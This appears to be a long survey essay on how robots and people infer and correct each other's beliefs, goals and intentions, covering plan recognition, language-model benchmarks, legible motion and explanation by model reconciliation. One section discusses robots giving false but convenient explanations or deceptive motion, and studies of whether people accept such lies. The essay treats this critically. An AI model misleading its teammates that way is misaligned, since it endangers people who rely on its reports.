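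The robot can also act to get more information. According to *Active Goal Recognition* (2019), most methods assume that the observer only watches, but an observer that acts has to combine planning its own actions with interpreting the other agent's. The robot might move to where it can see the kit, or ask her over the radio what she is doing.

A question takes time and attention, so it is worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does. Here it could, because the robot can leave room A to her if she is searching it. But if she only came for the kit and the robot crosses the room off its list, nobody will search it.

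### Recognising a plan

Beliefs and desires don't determine which of two equally good rooms she will choose. To infer her intention, the robot has to work out which plan she is carrying out, a task called plan recognition. Many methods use a library of possible plans. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes how they search it for plans that contain all the actions seen so far. If the robot sees her collect a rope and walk to the stairwell, it looks for plans that involve both. The robot will miss any plan that the programmers didn't think of.

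A robot can do without a library if it can plan. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, start from a list of possible goals and calculate two costs for each goal $G$. One, $c(G, O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$. The other, $c(G, \neg O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. Then

$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\neg O \mid G)} = \exp\big(-\beta\,[\,c(G,O) - c(G,\neg O)\,]\big)$$

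where $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses cheap plans. The observed actions support a goal strongly if avoiding them would have made it more expensive to reach.

Suppose she is crossing a hall towards three doors in the far wall, one straight ahead and one on either side, and can only step forwards or sideways. Her first step is forwards. That step is on a shortest route to every door, but it is stronger evidence for the middle one. She could have reached a side door in the same number of steps by starting sideways towards it, so the difference in steps is zero. The middle door is four steps away, and starting sideways would have made it six, so the difference is −2. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of her first step is 0.88 if she wants the middle door and 0.5 if she wants either of the others. If the doors were equally likely beforehand, the middle one now has a probability of 0.47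 and the others 0.27 each.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including deliveries and kitchen tasks. They generated a plan for a goal hidden from the program, then showed the program some of the plan's actions. When the program used an exact planner and saw half the actions, the true goal was always among those it rated most likely. When it saw a tenth of the actions, the true goal was among them at least 75% of the time, though often tied with others. In the slowest kind of problem, which involved spelling words with blocks, the exact planner took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. A faster planner took less than a minute on these problems but was less accurate.

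These tests assume that the robot and the person both know the starting situation completely. Under that assumption, the person can't be wrong about which doors are locked, so a robot using this method alone can't recognise that she is heading for a locked door because she thinks it is unlocked.

The survey also notes that the great majority of methods assume the person doesn't know anyone is watching. In "intended" recognition, she does know. A robot's teammate usually knows and may act partly to inform the robot, as the teaching models for values assume. If she points her torch at a door to show it to the robot, a program that looks only for efficient plans will treat this as wasted effort.

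### When she changes her mind

Most of these methods look for one goal that explains everything the person has done. If she walks towards room A, then changes her mind and goes to room B, they treat the whole path as an inefficient route to B.

A robot that assumes a person's intention is fixed can be slow to notice when it changes. Suppose a person intends to search either room A or room B, and each step towards a room is twice as likely if she intends to search that room as if she intends to search the other. After she takes four steps towards A, a robot that started with even odds gives A a probability of 0.94. If she then turns towards B, the robot needs four more steps to get back to even odds, and it favours B only after the fifth.

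Now suppose the robot allows a 10% chance, before each new step, that she has switched. After four steps towards A it is less sure, at 0.87, but if she then turns towards B, it favours B after only two steps. A higher chance of switching would make it react faster still, but leave it less certain while she sticks to her plan. In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues compared models in which goals could change with others in which goals stayed fixed or included stops along the way. They treat a simple rule based on the direction of movement as a limiting case of changing goals. If her goal can change freely at every moment, her earlier steps give no information about where she is going now.

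Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, called recognizing abandoned plans a significant open problem for real systems. Their solution revises the observer's probabilistic model.

A fixed chance of switching is also too crude for intentions in Bratman's sense, because someone who learns that her plan won't work has to reconsider it. If the robot knows that the door to A is jammed, it should expect her to turn back when she gets there, whatever she has done so far.

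When a person changes plans, the robot should also distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in desires. The student who found the Lebanese truck changed his plan because he had learned something, while his taste in food stayed the same. The 2017 model handles this case well because it keeps desires fixed during an episode and lets beliefs change. But if someone stops wanting something halfway through, the model can't represent that change and has to account for her actions in another way.

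### What teammates in a kitchen noticed

All of this evidence comes from animations and simulated plans. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Jack Kolb and Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to estimate what real people knew while they worked with a simulated robot. Thirty participants played a version of the soup-cooking game Overcooked and could see only a limited area in front of them. Every 30 seconds the game paused and asked them two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups they could make.

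The robot kept a record of the objects it had seen and where they were. To estimate what the person knew, it kept only the parts of this record that had also been in her field of view. Kolb and Feigh compared two ways of answering questions from the filtered record. One used a separate handwritten rule for each question. The other gave the same record to the language model GPT-4 and asked it to answer as the person would. They ran both methods afterwards on recordings of the games, so the robot never acted on its estimates.

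The poster for *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* reports that people were roughly 60–80% accurate about the kitchen. The two methods, GPT-4 and the rules, predicted people's answers with roughly 50–75% accuracy. GPT-4 did somewhat better than the rules when the robot could see everything, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The two did equally well when the robot's view was limited.

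If people answered correctly 60–80% of the time, a robot that assumed they knew everything would have predicted their answers with 60–80% accuracy, so modelling what each person had seen apparently added nothing. Kolb and Feigh found few cases in which a player went long without seeing a change that mattered for the questions. Players seem to have seen most of the changes but not always remembered or understood them, and neither method allowed for that.

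Limiting the robot's own view didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of the rules. Kolb and Feigh attribute this to how their program resolves conflicting information. That may be right, but the model also adds so little to begin with that limiting the robot's view couldn't reduce its benefit by much.

Filtering the robot's record also carries the robot's mistakes over into its picture of the person. In one game, a player put a plate down where the robot couldn't see. The robot's record still showed the plate in the player's hands, so the robot concluded that the player believed the plate was still in hand. The robot also can't credit a person with knowledge that the robot itself lacks. If a searcher hears a voice in room A and the robot doesn't record it, the robot won't know that she heard it. Inverse planning could partly fill this gap, because a sudden turn towards A is evidence that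 she heard or saw something.

### Language models as mind-readers

Language models don't need a handwritten rule for each question. Researchers increasingly test whether these models can use what they infer about a teammate. In MindPower, a set of 590 video examples described in *MindHelper* (2026), each example shows someone who has a false belief or an unstated goal. The model has to state the person's beliefs, desires and intentions, and then decide how to help.

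*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind (answering questions about what others know) from *functional* theory of mind (acting on the answers). Its benchmark contains 300 tasks in a simulated 3D house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, an agent may have to put an object in a cabinet that only its teammate can identify. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so that failures would mostly reflect poor coordination.

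On the harder half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Counting single attempts, they completed about 5% of the tasks, although they answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly. On the standard half, they averaged about 19% on both measures.

The size of the gap depends on the choice of tasks, because the program that wrote the hard tasks worked mainly from examples that leading models had already failed. Low completion rates were therefore partly built in. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent told its partner something important only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part but never made sure that a teammate who needed to know was aware of it.

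Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, tried to separate the steps between understanding a situation and acting well in it. Six models read accounts of agents' movements, actions and messages in a simulated house. The models had to infer what each agent had seen and, from that, where the agent thought the objects were. They also directed the agents through household tasks, with and without a correct list of the agents' beliefs.

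| Model | Beliefs inferred correctly | Tasks completed without the list | Tasks completed with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49% | 5 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 38 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99% | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The list raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 55% to 75%, so some of its failures evidently came from not knowing what the agents believed. With the list, the smallest model, a 9B model, answered all 218 questions about where an agent thought an object was, but it still failed 32 of the 40 tasks. Answering those questions took little more than looking up an entry, while completing a task also required choosing goals and giving the agents work. The 9B model gave no assignments in 35 of its 40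 attempts with the list and mostly sent the agents exploring.

The three strongest models completed nearly every task, so household coordination of this kind is no longer hard for them. Claude did so despite getting more than a quarter of the beliefs wrong, presumably because most of them didn't matter for the task. But outdated beliefs, which a teammate most needs to notice, were harder than average for all six models. Of 247 such beliefs, Gemini identified 233, GPT 218, Claude 158 and Qwen3.5-27B only 100.

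Yin and colleagues also had the models schedule meetings for people with different information about each other's calendars. In one comparison, Claude correctly inferred all 455 sets of beliefs but found the best schedule for only 309 of them. A good schedule is also weak evidence of theory of mind, because a model could often find one without considering the person's beliefs. In about 96% of the cases that all six models answered, the best schedule given the true calendars was also the best given what the person believed.

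Each model attempted each task once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. The models also had an easier job than a robot watching a person, because they read a written account of events instead of interpreting camera images, and simple rules determined the correct answers. An agent in the simulated house registers what it observes and keeps believing it until new evidence arrives, but the cooks in Kolb and Feigh's kitchen often couldn't say what had just happened in front of them. A model that scores 99% on the simulated agents could therefore be wrong about a person far more often.

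## How can a person find out what a robot believes, wants and intends?

A robot's designers can make it move and speak in ways that show its human partner what it believes, wants and intends. She should therefore find the robot easier to understand than it finds her, since it mostly has to infer what she is thinking.

### Moving so that the goal is obvious

Suppose the robot is crossing a hall to door B, and the person will take door A as soon as she is sure the robot is going to B. Door A is 12 metres straight ahead of the robot. Door B is 5 metres to the right of A, so it is 13 metres from the robot. If the robot drives straight at B, it also gets closer to A for most of the way, so for several metres she can't tell which door it is heading for.

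A person who already knows a robot's goal would expect it to take the direct route. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call motion that matches this expectation *predictable*. They call motion *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early, and they found that the two properties can conflict.

To find a legible path, the robot needs a model of how she will interpret its movements. Dragan and colleagues assume that she works backwards from the robot's actions, as in inverse planning. Let $S$ be the robot's starting point, $Q$ its current position, and $V_G(x)$ the cost of the cheapest path from $x$ to goal $G$. Then their model gives

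$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto \exp\big(V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\big)\,P(G)$$

The difference in the brackets is how much closer the robot has come to $G$. The legibility of a whole path $\xi$ is the probability she gives to the true goal $G^*$, averaged over the journey:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

$T$ is the length of the journey in time. The weight $f(t)$, for example $T - t$, makes early moments count more.

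We assume that each metre in the hall carries a penalty of one unit and that both doors are equally likely at first. The table compares three ways the robot could begin.

| First move | Metres closer to B | Metres closer to A | Probability of B | Length of whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres straight towards B | 5 | 4.4 | 0.65 | 13 metres |
| 5 metres sideways to the right | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 17 metres |
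| 10 metres sideways to the right | 0 | −3.6 | 0.97 | 23 metres |

Going 5 metres sideways adds 4 metres to the route, but makes her much more certain of the goal. (A program that optimises the score would normally produce a curve instead of a right angle.) After 10 metres sideways, the robot is no closer to door B than when it started. The model still gives B a probability of 0.97, because the robot has moved away from A and the model includes no other explanation. A real person would probably think the robot was lost.

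Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, noticed that their program could sometimes exaggerate a motion without limit, so they capped how inefficient the path could be. They tested several caps on 297 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal. A moderate cap gave the best average score. With a cap eight times as high, the average hardly fell, but people either guessed immediately or waited until the end. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident, and more often right, with the moderate cap than with either the shortest path or the most exaggerated one.

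*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) reports an earlier experiment that compared direct and exaggerated paths for a dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot called HERB. People identified the goal sooner from the exaggerated paths. The average score was 6.75 for exaggerated paths and 5.73 for direct ones, while random guessing would give 2.5. The difference was significant, but the effect was small.

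People found HERB's exaggerated reach no more surprising than its direct one, which was a problem for the theory. When the researchers asked five newcomers how they thought HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A robot can only exaggerate relative to what its observer expects, so it needs some information about how that person expects it to move.

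Legible motion also has limits that even a perfect model of the observer would not remove. If there are three doors in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one, the most legible path is the direct one, because a curve to either side would suggest a different door. The method also reveals only the robot's goal, not how committed the robot is to it.

Motion can convey a few beliefs as well. When a person steers a robot that helps her with a task, the robot has no goal of its own to reveal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has the robot move in a way that shows what it thinks her goal is, and signal its confidence through how much control it takes. But the robot can't show by moving that a corridor on the other side of the building has collapsed, so it has to tell her.

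### Explaining a plan by changing the person's model

The robot might set off along a corridor 8 units long when the person's map shows another that is only 5. If she asks why, the robot can answer that rubble blocks the shorter one, and the plan then makes sense to her.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe this kind of explanation formally. The robot's model, $\mathcal{M}^R$, contains the state of the world as the robot takes it to be, its goal, and its possible actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The person's model, $\mathcal{M}^H$, is her approximation of the robot's. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest in $\mathcal{M}^R$ but not in $\mathcal{M}^H$. An explanation is a set of changes that turns $\mathcal{M}^H$ into a new model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, and it is *complete* if

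$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the changed model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. So after a complete explanation, the person can't think of a better plan than the robot's. The robot looks for the complete explanation with the fewest changes.

Suppose her model differs from the robot's in four ways. She doesn't know that rubble blocks the short corridor, that the kitchen floor has collapsed, or that the basement is flooded, and she thinks the kitchen door is locked when it is open. A route through the kitchen would cost 6 if it were passable, but she thinks the door is locked, so once she hears about the rubble, the lowest-cost route in her model costs 8. The robot doesn't need to mention the other three differences.

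However, this explanation can stop working if she later learns that the kitchen door is open, because she will then wonder why the robot didn't go that way. The robot could prevent this by also mentioning the kitchen floor at the start. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if nothing else she learns from the robot's model can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here has two parts.

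A program can find the smallest complete explanation by starting from $\mathcal{M}^H$ and changing one fact at a time to match $\mathcal{M}^R$. After each change it runs a planner to check whether the robot's plan is now optimal. It tries single changes before pairs and pairs before triples, so the first explanation that works is also the shortest. Four differences give 16 possible models to check, and ten give 1,024. To save time, the program first tries facts that affect either the robot's plan or the plan the person would expect. For monotonic explanations, it works backwards from $\mathcal{M}^R$ to find the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned.

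In simulated problems about planetary rovers, the smallest explanation included only one or two of the ten differences between the human and robot models, but in delivery problems it included four or all of the five. For four problems about stacking blocks, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. A version of the search with quicker checks sometimes stopped too early, and in two of the delivery problems it produced three changes when a complete explanation needed five.

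The method requires the robot to know $\mathcal{M}^H$, which roboticists have called unrealistic for robots that assist people. It also assumes that the person plans as well as the robot does, but a tired searcher who hears that the short corridor is blocked may not realize that the corridor of cost 8 is now the best. Every change to her model brings it closer to the robot's, so if the robot has mistaken a shadow for rubble, its explanation will pass the mistake on to her.

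### Testing the explanations on people

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up to the 2017 paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea in a mock search and rescue. In the first of two studies, 22 people played the robot. Each had an accurate map and had to justify 12 plans to a teammate whose map was outdated. They did this by marking changes on the teammate's map.

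Most participants who only had to show that their plans were correct and optimal marked every difference between the maps. Most of those who also had to use as little information as possible gave the smallest complete explanation. People evidently can produce the kind of explanation the program searches for, but they don't do so by default, at least when the maps are small and there is no hurry. Some participants also added written comparisons with the route their teammate would have expected. In both groups, participants were more convinced that map changes were necessary than that these changes were enough.

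In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's plans was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested one usually judged the plan correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

The results for complete explanations are weak evidence that participants paid attention to the content. The right answer after a complete explanation was always that the plan was optimal, so someone who took any explanation as a good sign would have done just as well. Other explanations covered only the steps in the robot's plan, and on some maps they could not prove it optimal. Participants mostly judged those correctly too, so they must have been paying attention to the content.

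A robot can also avoid explaining itself by choosing the plan the person expects, if that plan is possible. In this study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations with 2.5 changes, while the plans that needed no explanation had a cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the penalties, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a plan.

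### Explaining what the robot wants

In principle a robot can explain its goal in the same way, since the goal is part of $\mathcal{M}^R$. Competing goals are harder to explain because the person has to understand how much weight the robot gives each one. Sanneman and Shah divide these explanations into those that describe the reward function and those that show the behaviour it produces.

The full list of features and weights is the most complete description, but a person may struggle to keep a long list in mind or to predict from it what the robot will do. The robot can instead list only the most important features, or use abstractions that combine several features into one. For example, a search robot might combine heat, smoke and weak floors into "danger".

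An abstraction can mislead the person if its parts have very different weights. Suppose the robot gives danger a weight of 0.40, made up of 0.30 for heat, 0.08 for smoke and 0.02 for weak floors. She hears that danger matters a great deal to the robot and assumes it will avoid weak floors, but it will cross one to save a few seconds.

If the features mean nothing to a person, the robot can show her examples of behaviour. It could demonstrate the best and worst routes according to its reward function, or show what it would do in a few important situations, where the best action is worth far more than the worst. The entrance to a burning room is a better example than an empty corridor, where most choices lead to about the same result. The robot could also break down the value of each action, for instance by showing that room B scores 6 for speed and −2 for danger, while room A scores 3 for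 speed and 0 for danger.

In the experiments for her thesis, Sanneman compared a broad range of these techniques. She varied the number of features in the reward function, the number of tasks people had to do at once, and the number of robots doing them. Together, the results suggest a trade-off, in which more direct and complete information about the reward function added more to people's workload. Abstractions seemed a promising compromise if they suited the task and the person using them.

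She also found that people rated scenarios with more robots more favourably, even though more robots mean more to keep track of. She suggests this is because several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than a few with complicated ones.

A searcher who is watching a ceiling and listening to a radio has little attention left for a list of weights. The robot should probably explain its priorities before the search and then mention them only when they lead it to do something she wouldn't expect.

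### Whether the explanation matches the reasoning

An explanation can satisfy someone without describing what made the robot act. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives the example of a robot that solves a difficult mathematics problem with a complex formula, then explains the solution with a simple figure. Everything it tells the user may be true, even though it didn't use the figure to solve the problem.

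*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) looked at eight studies, including the Scout game, and found that none had checked whether the robot's explanations matched its internal reasoning. All eight had asked people to evaluate the robots or their explanations. The explanations may have been accurate, but a robot that gave plausible but inaccurate ones could also have done well in these studies.

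If a robot uses a planner, an engineer can check the robot's explanation against its model, $\mathcal{M}^R$. If the robot says it avoided a corridor because of rubble, the engineer can look for the rubble in $\mathcal{M}^R$, delete it and run the planner again. If the robot now takes the corridor, the explanation was right.

There is no such entry to delete in a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written or spoken instructions into motor commands. If a second program explains the robot's actions, it may simply be guessing from the images and the movements, as an onlooker would.

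An engineer can look inside such a network by training a *probe*, a small program that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal activity. The engineer could record this activity while the robot faces blocked and clear corridors, then train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on new corridors, the activity contains information about whether a corridor is blocked, but the network may not use that information to steer. To find out, the engineer would have to put the robot in front of a clear corridor, change the activity to the pattern for a blocked one, and see whether the robot turns back.

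Intentions are harder to probe than beliefs of this kind, because the engineer can check whether a corridor was blocked but can't look up what the robot intended in each training example. The engineer could label each example with the robot's next action instead, but a probe trained on those labels might only predict the next movement, without showing whether the network has settled on a plan.

Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that the robot and the person should build an explicit model of the situation together and update it as they work. The robot would then commit to an interpretation of what is happening and what the person intends, in a form that both can use. Kwok and colleagues think that learning a single opaque model for control may not work for robots that collaborate with people, because human situations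 are too ambiguous and changeable for anyone to verify the model's behaviour in advance.

Kwok and colleagues' position paper includes no experiment. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is that programmers have traditionally written models of beliefs, desires and intentions by hand, which doesn't scale to complex real surroundings. They point to hybrid systems in which a language model proposes general rules and a logical solver checks them. The shared model also has to be simple enough to update in real time, yet detailed enough to cover what matters to the people involved.

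An explicit model makes the robot's reports trustworthy only if the model controls what the robot does. Engineers could add one to a neural controller that still steers by camera images without using the model. The robot could then report that it believes a corridor is blocked while driving into that corridor.

### False explanations that work

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot searching for a short explanation could also give one it knows to be false. They therefore require every change an explanation makes to the person's model to match the robot's own model.

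The robot might take a longer route because three shorter ones, which all start at the building's west door, are each blocked by rubble further inside. The smallest true explanation has to mention three piles of rubble, but the false claim "The west door is jammed" rules out all three routes at once. A program that may change any fact in the person's model tries single changes first, so it finds the false explanation before the true one, even if nobody has given the robot a motive to deceive. The person may then never look behind the door, which actually opens, and the casualty could be lying just inside.

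A robot's motion can mislead in the same way. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception. A robot that can work out which path makes its real goal obvious can also work out which path suggests a different goal.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online to judge scenarios set during a search after an earthquake. In one, the searcher tells a teammate that a door is blocked because this is quicker than describing all the rubble. In another, the searcher falsely reports that an area is clear, to steer the teammate elsewhere. One group imagined doing this to a human teammate, another judged a robot that did it to a person, and a third imagined doing it to a robot.

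People disagreed sharply, and most opinions were clearly for or against. Overall, they judged a robot that misled a person much as they judged a person who did so. They were more willing to mislead a robot, and in that case about 60% accepted the lie about the door. If the teammate was going to find out, people still supported this lie only when the teammate was a robot.

These answers only weakly support letting robots lie. The questions stated that the false information would improve the team's performance or explain the plan more effectively, which a real robot couldn't be sure of. Participants also judged the lie as the liar or as an onlooker, and none of them learned afterwards that a robot had deceived them. The answers changed when the teammate would find out, which suggests that many people who accepted the lie did so only on condition that it stayed secret, and a team can't openly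 adopt that as a rule.

The case for white lies is that communication in a disaster may be slow, and a shorter message could save time or even a life. In a 2019 version of the work, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss the morality of such lies by comparison with doctors and patients. But the searcher isn't much like a patient, because she makes her own decisions throughout the search, based partly on what the robot tells her.

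Lies may also make people stop believing honest explanations. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* raises this objection but leaves open how much lying people would tolerate from an otherwise useful robot. People can't be relied on to spot the false explanations either. The finding that gives *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) its title comes from a study with news headlines and trivia. A searcher is arguably worse off than someone reading headlines, because she often can't see the place the robot is describing.

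The robot in the example could be just as brief without lying if it said that there is no way through on the west side. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people about a similar statement, which was true although the searcher hadn't reasoned in those terms. When a human teammate gave the explanation, only 15% objected and more than half approved. Support was about ten points higher when a robot gave it. But to find such a statement, the program needs facts about whole areas as well as individual piles of rubble, and someone has to supply them.

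Even a true and complete explanation can leave the person with false beliefs. The robot that mentioned only the short corridor knew that she was wrong about the kitchen and the basement, but it didn't correct her because neither mistake affected the answer to her question. That is reasonable if she only wants to understand the plan. If she is about to go to the basement, the robot should tell her about the water without being asked.

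Programmers can make a planner give only true explanations by adding a simple restriction to its search. They can't impose the same restriction on a language model that explains a neural controller, because they have no list of the controller's beliefs to check the model's explanations against.

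## How can a person and a robot correct each other's beliefs?

A robot that explains its plan changes the person's model to match its own, which helps only if the robot is right. In the search of the damaged building, the person and the robot each have only part of the evidence. The person's report favours room A by two to one, and the robot's sensor reading favours room B by eight to one.

### Exchanging evidence instead of splitting the difference

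The person gives room B a probability of 1/3 based on her own evidence, while the robot gives it 8/9. Pooling their evidence gives 0.8. Averaging their probabilities gives about 0.61, which is too low because it weights both opinions equally, although the robot's reading is much stronger evidence than her report.

Averaging also fails when the two agree. If her report had favoured B by two to one, she would have given B a probability of 2/3. The average would then be 0.78, so the robot would become less sure of B after hearing evidence for it. Pooling the evidence gives odds of sixteen to one, a probability of 0.94.

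In the original search, starting with B is better whether the probability is 0.61 or 0.8, so averaging would do no harm. But suppose entering B first carries a danger that the person and the robot would each count as a loss of 2 points. Before subtracting this loss, starting with B is worth 1.3 points more than starting with A at a probability of 0.61, and 3.6 points more at 0.8. A pair that averages would therefore start with A, and a pair that pools its evidence would start with B.

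If both began with even odds and have independent evidence, they only need to exchange probabilities, because each can work out from the other's probability how strong the other's evidence is. They need to say more if their evidence might overlap. For example, she might favour B because she saw the robot's own heat reading on her screen. She would then also say 8/9, and a robot that took this as new evidence would count the same reading twice, multiplying its odds of 8 to 1 by 8 and becoming 98% sure. The robot could prevent this by asking her why she favours B.

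### A loop for finding the missing fact

Moorman and colleagues propose a way to run such an exchange with lists of facts instead of probabilities. They start from everything the pair would need to know to complete the task in a way that satisfies both, including each one's abilities and preferences. The person and the robot each know only part of this, and each uses that part to make a plan and predict the other's. The pair then looks for a set of explanations, some from each side, that brings each one's plan as close as possible to what the other expects. The pair stops once both plans are close enough to those expectations, so the person and the robot don't have to tell each other everything.

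Suppose the robot expects her to climb the stairs to room A, but she walks out of the building.

1. The robot interrupts because she has done something it didn't predict. It tells her what it expected and what it saw, and asks her to explain the difference. She can also start the exchange herself by interrupting the robot.
2. She answers that the stairs are rotten. A language model reads her answer, works out whether she or the robot lacks information, and proposes a fact to add.
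3. Here the robot lacks the fact, so a language model adds it to the robot's planning model, and the robot tells her what has changed. If she had said that she was going round to the back door, which the robot knows is jammed, the robot would have told her about the door instead.
4. She repeats what the robot has told her, so that both know she understood it.

The paper proposes an experiment but reports no results. A person and a robot would host a dinner party together, with tasks such as choosing a dish, cooking and setting the table. Each would start with some of the relevant facts. The researchers would count how many facts would need editing to make the person's and the robot's lists of beliefs match, and how many to make the person's final list match the truth.

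In this experiment, all the facts that the person and the robot start with are correct. That makes the problem much easier, because adding a true fact to other true facts can't introduce an error. If the person were wrong about the stairs, the loop would pass the mistake to the robot without anyone checking the stairs.

A robot that waits for a surprise before correcting a person's belief can also act too late. If she wrongly thinks the stairs are sound, the robot may find out only when she starts to climb them.

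*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), which cites the proposal, tests a similar exchange on a working robot, a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user starts the exchange by asking why the robot can't do something, such as grasp "the greenish cup". A language model then compares the question with the robot's records. It checks whether the robot has any record of such cups, whether it can grasp the cup, whether it has located one nearby, and whether some unmet condition prevents the grasp. The answer that accounts for the problem becomes the explanation.

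A person can accept the robot's explanation or contradict it. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the person can reply that it is closed, and the robot updates its record. If the robot hasn't located a cup, a model that handles both images and text searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. The person can correct only the robot's beliefs about the current scene, because teaching it a new kind of object or skill often takes an expert.

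The researchers tested the language part on 40 situations, running each three times. The robot correctly explained every case in which it had failed to locate an object. It was right about unmet conditions 79% of the time and about how to recover 78% of the time. A model that saw the same images but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three, which makes sense because images don't show what the robot believes. The researchers also demonstrated the exchange on the real robot, but they ran no user study, so it is unclear whether users would ask the right questions or find the answers helpful.

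### Deciding what is worth saying

*GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), short for "goal-oriented mental alignment", describes a robot that speaks when doing so would change what a person is going to do. A robot that waits for questions may never mention something the person doesn't know to ask about, and one that reports everything will distract them.

The robot keeps a set of guesses about what the person believes. For each fact $s$ that it is sure of, it uses a planner to predict what she would do if she knew $s$, and compares this with what she will probably do now. The value of telling her is

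$$R(\text{share } s) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_H^{+s} \,\|\, \pi_H\big) - C$$

where $\pi_H$ is her predicted plan, $\pi_H^{+s}$ is her plan once she knows $s$, and $C$ is the cost of speaking. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The robot calculates the value of *asking* her about something with the same formula, but with its own plan in place of hers. It assigns silence a value of zero and picks the option with the highest value.

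Suppose the robot thinks she will go to room A with probability 0.9 and to room B with probability 0.1. If she knew about the heat reading, these would become 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.1) \approx 1.36$. If the penalty for speaking is 0.5, telling her scores 0.86, so the robot speaks. It also knows that the basement is flooded, but she has no plans to go there. Telling her this would not change the probabilities, so it scores −0.5.

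Ying and colleagues first tested GOMA with a simulated person. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, the two cooks worked in separate rooms and hot food went cold, so each needed to know how far the other had got. The researchers added up the steps, the messages and a penalty for cold food, so a lower total was better. The total was 58.1 with GOMA, 65.1 when nobody spoke, and 72.0 when the robot reported every finished step and regularly asked for updates.

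In the household simulator VirtualHome, the pair had to find objects for tasks such as setting a table. With GOMA, they were 56% faster than one person working alone (100% faster would mean half as many steps). A robot run by a language model sent about three messages per task, but only about objects it was looking for itself. Another robot, which mentioned objects at random, sent more than five.

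Twelve people then tried each version. They were fastest with GOMA and rated it highest. The robot that mentioned objects at random was no better than a silent one, because people stopped paying attention to it. Participants thought that only the GOMA robot understood their goal, although the language-model robot inferred goals by the same method. When a robot tells someone where the forks are, it evidently also shows her that it knows she wants forks. The study was small, and the language-model robot dates from 2023, so its poor performance doesn't show what current models can do.

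The formula gives a message a higher score for changing her plan, whether or not the new plan is better. A message that sends her down a different but equally good corridor could score as highly as one that keeps her off a weak floor. Ying and colleagues chose the formula as a stand-in for a message's effect on the whole task because that effect is hard to estimate.

GOMA also exchanges only beliefs that one side holds with near certainty, and it assumes that the listener adopts them. This can leave weaker evidence unused. Suppose the person and the robot each have independent evidence that favours B by three to one, so each is 75% sure. If they combined their evidence, they would be 90% sure. But if the robot exchanges only beliefs above 85%, it will neither share its evidence nor ask for the person's.

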